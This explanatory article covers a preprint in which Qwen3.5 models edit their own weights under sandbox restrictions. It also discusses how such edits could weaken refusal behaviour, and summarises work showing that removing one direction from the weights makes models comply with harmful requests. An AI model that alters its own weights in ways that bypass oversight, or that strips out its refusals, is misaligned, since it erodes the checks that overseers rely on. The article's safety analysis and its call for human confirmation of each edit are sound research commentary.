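Fan and colleagues tested that on 19 November 2026, in a preprint (a paper released before peer review). They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with about 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and asked it to become better at competition mathematics. A session goes like this:

1. The model answers 256 practice problems and receives the graded results.
2. In each turn, it can run Python code on the weights, answer more practice problems, or read its hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.
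3. It writes an edit and compares the edited version with the original.
4. It submits the edit or withdraws it.

The model can run the network up to 20 times and code up to 200 times. The copy doing the reasoning keeps its original weights throughout, and the edit affects only the copy under test, so this is self-modification in the wider sense, as with Claude Code.

The Python session disables gradients and blocks any code that would calculate them or run a training algorithm. It also has no graphics processor and can't load a second model. The model therefore has to work out each change itself, usually by writing a short program that applies a rule to many weights.

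The session does not allow edits to the table that turns tokens into numbers, the final normalisation, or the output layer that turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. It also blocks edits that multiply a whole block of weights by one number, because that would work like changing the setting that makes a model's choices more or less random. The instructions forbid making the model stop thinking early on every problem.

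To measure an edit, the framework runs a paired test. The original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. If there are m problems with n answers each, the measured change is

$$\hat{\delta}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i,\qquad d_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g^{1}_{ij}-g^{0}_{ij}\right)$$

Here g is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The superscript is 1 for the edited version and 0 for the original. In one test, each version answered 39 problems three times. The edit turned 14 answers from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, a net gain of 10 correct answers out of 117, or 8.5 percentage points.

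Pairing means that neither version gets an easier set of problems. Some luck remains, because the same weights and seed can produce different answers on different runs. The model might also try many edits and pick one that happens to suit its practice problems. In later sessions, the researchers therefore set aside 300 problems that the model couldn't read or use. Before the model submits an edit, the framework tests it once on 256 of these problems and reports the result. The model can't influence the test, but it still decides what to do about the result.

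### A rank-one edit in two dimensions

One of the tools in the session weakens a chosen direction in what a layer writes to the hidden state. It replaces a matrix of weights W with

$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

where u is a direction of length 1 and α is the share of it to remove. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the edit works. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad u=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

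Multiplying gives

$$u^{\top}W=(2,\ 3),\qquad u u^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.8\\1.6&2.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows of the last matrix are multiples of (2, 3), so mathematicians say that it has rank one. Subtracting half of it from W gives

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.1\\0.2&1.8\end{pmatrix}$$

All four weights have changed, but the effect depends on the input:

| Input | Old output | New output | What happened |
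|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (1.5, 2) | The output lay along u, so the edit halved it |
| (3, −2) | (4, −3) | (4, −3) | The output was at right angles to u, so it stayed the same |
| (4, −1) | (7, 1) | (5.5, −1) | The edit halved only the part along u |

To choose u, the 27B model compared answers that had finished with answers that had run out of tokens. It first edited late layers, where the hidden states differed most, but found in tests that this made results worse. It then moved to layer 8, averaged the hidden states of 20 answers of each kind, and set u to the direction from one average to the other. It removed 5% of that direction from two matrices. On 490 problems that no session had seen, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small gain that was barely statistically significant.

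### Eight sessions and three edits

Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with the reserved check. The model produced by each submitted edit answered the same 490 problems eight times. The original model scored 57.2%.

| Session | The model's edit | Change on reserved check | Score on the 490 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large change to one setting in 7 layers | +2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reversal of one direction in the last layer | +6.6 points | 61.3% |
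| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | No check | Withdrawn |
| 5 | Small change to memory decay in 1 layer | +0.2 points | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Small change to memory decay in 9 layers | +0.2 points | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Small change to one setting in 48 layers | +2.5 points | 63.8% |

The edit in session 2 was rank-one, but with α = 5. In the worked example, this would turn (3, 4) into (−12, −16), reversing its direction and making it four times as strong. The best edit, in session 8, was simpler. Most of the model's layers keep a running summary of the text, and a setting called the time-step bias affects how quickly older material fades from it. The model raised this bias by 0.5 in all 48 of these layers. Its stated reason was that faster fading would make its long reasoning less likely to get stuck.

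The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be luck. Session 1's gain could easily be luck, even though its edit did as well on the reserved check as session 8's. The check was useful for rejecting edits with almost no effect, but it poorly predicted how much the others would help. It used only 512 answers from each version and cut them off at 4,096 tokens, while the final test had 3,920 answers and allowed 16,384 tokens.

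### Repairing a damaged copy

If an edit fails, the model may be bad at editing, or the weakness may have no simple cause in its weights. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers also created a fault that they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers with 200 times the spread of the matrix's usual values. The copy then got every problem wrong. The undamaged model had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupt.

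The model first looked for the damage in the earliest layers, but its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. In one layer 30 matrix, the largest weight was 1,397 times the median, while no other matrix it checked had a ratio above about 162. In the damaged matrix and 19 others, it reduced every weight larger than 15 times the median to that limit. The repaired copy scored 33.0% on 200 problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

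The model found the right matrix but changed too many others. When the researchers applied only its change to layer 30, the copy scored 55.0%. The repair shrank the random numbers until they did little harm, but it didn't recover any of the lost weights. The rest of the network could work without those eight rows.

The model tested its repair only on written mathematics, but the repair also helped with images. Across six sets of image problems, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%. The improvement on images makes sense for a fault that affected everything the network did, and is good evidence that the model had found the cause.

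### What the smaller models did

The researchers gave the same task to three smaller models from the Qwen3.5 family:

- The 2B model made no edit. About nine in ten of its code runs failed, and it wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights".
- The 4B model ran 17 paired tests, in which the original solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. It kept adding changes anyway, until it had altered 240 blocks of weights. It withdrew them all at the end.
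- The 9B model added random noise to some of its weights and submitted the result. Its score fell from 47.5% to 0%.

The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong. Like a software test suite without regression tests, this could detect an improvement but not a loss. In all three models' repair sessions, the damaged copy stayed at 0%. The 9B model's code once printed a figure for the damaged matrix that was about eight times as high as for any other matrix, but the model didn't comment on it.

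Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability of models to edit their own weights emerges with size. The repair results support this, because all four sizes worked under almost the same conditions. The evidence from models editing their own weights is weaker, because each smaller model had only one complete session, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Under that limit, the 27B model also withdrew its edit. It succeeded only in later sessions with shorter answers, which allowed it to run more tests, and the smaller models had no such sessions. All four models also come from one family, so a model with a different design might behave differently.

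### Whether the gains add up

In the preprint, each of the eight sessions began from the model's original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The scores of 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8% therefore came from three separate attempts on the same starting model. The summary nevertheless claims that the model "keeps getting better", with accuracy that only rises over the eight sessions.

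The sessions differed only in their random seeds, so the order of their results was due to chance, and three different scores will come in rising order one time in six. If the sessions had run in reverse, the score of the model in use would have risen to 63.8%, then fallen to 61.3% and 57.8%. Testing whether gains accumulate would require starting a new session from the edited weights, which the researchers leave for future work.

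The gains also came mostly from finishing more answers, as they had for the small Qwen model. An unfinished answer counts as wrong. Dividing each score by the share of answers that finished shows how often a finished answer was right:

| Version | Answers finished | Correct answers | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86% |
| Session 2 | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Session 8 | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86% |

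The edited models finished more often, but their finished answers were no more likely to be right. Finishing more often is still useful to anyone who pays for each token. The original model might also have finished some of the extra answers with more tokens, since only 5.6% of its answers were stuck in a loop. Comparing the models at a much higher token limit would show how much of the gain remained.

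### What an accuracy test would miss

An edit to the weights affects everything the model does, including work unrelated to mathematics. Fan and colleagues tested the edited models on mathematics problems and also tested the repaired copy on images. They didn't measure whether any edit changed the models' values or which requests the models refused.

The preprint compares several of the 27B model's edits with earlier work by researchers who removed a direction from a network by hand. Its example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and others. They found a direction in several models' hidden states that led the models to refuse harmful requests, and removing it from the weights made them comply. Refusals are worth checking because the same mathematical operation can stop a model from rambling or from refusing, depending on u.

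An edit could also weaken refusals by accident if the direction it targets overlaps with the refusal direction. In the worked example, if the first number of the output also carried the signal to refuse, the edit would reduce that signal from 3 to 1.5 for the input (1, 1), although it was aimed only at u. If the two directions were at right angles, the signal would stay the same. Nobody has measured the overlap for the edits in the preprint.

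If the edit from session 8 makes older text fade faster in 48 layers, an instruction at the start of a long conversation, such as "never share a customer's address", might fade faster too. The model's other layers have direct access to the earlier text and might compensate. Mathematics problems are short and contain no such instruction, so the score would be the same whether or not this happened.

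A small safety test might not be enough. If an edit made the model comply with 1 in 200 of the harmful requests it used to refuse, a test with 100 randomly chosen requests would miss the change about 61% of the time, since 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. With 1,000 requests, the chance of missing it would fall below 1%. The tester also has to think of the right kind of request. To check refusals, the tester could give both versions the same requests, use the original model's responses as the standard, and flag every request that the edited model treats differently. To check values, someone would have to read the answers that differ and decide which are acceptable.

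The argument that an agent would protect its own goal is not very reassuring here, because it depends on the agent knowing what each change will do. The 27B model had no test for whether an edit had affected its values, and its task gave it no reason to check.

The researchers do call for such checks, writing that every new version a model makes of itself should be evaluated for safety as well as for the task, and be "confirmed by a person before it is used". They also point out that a person can read each edit and undo it, like a change to ordinary code. That is true of the edit from session 8, a single line that adds 0.5 to the time-step bias in 48 layers. But a person couldn't tell from that line whether the model would still keep a customer's address private.
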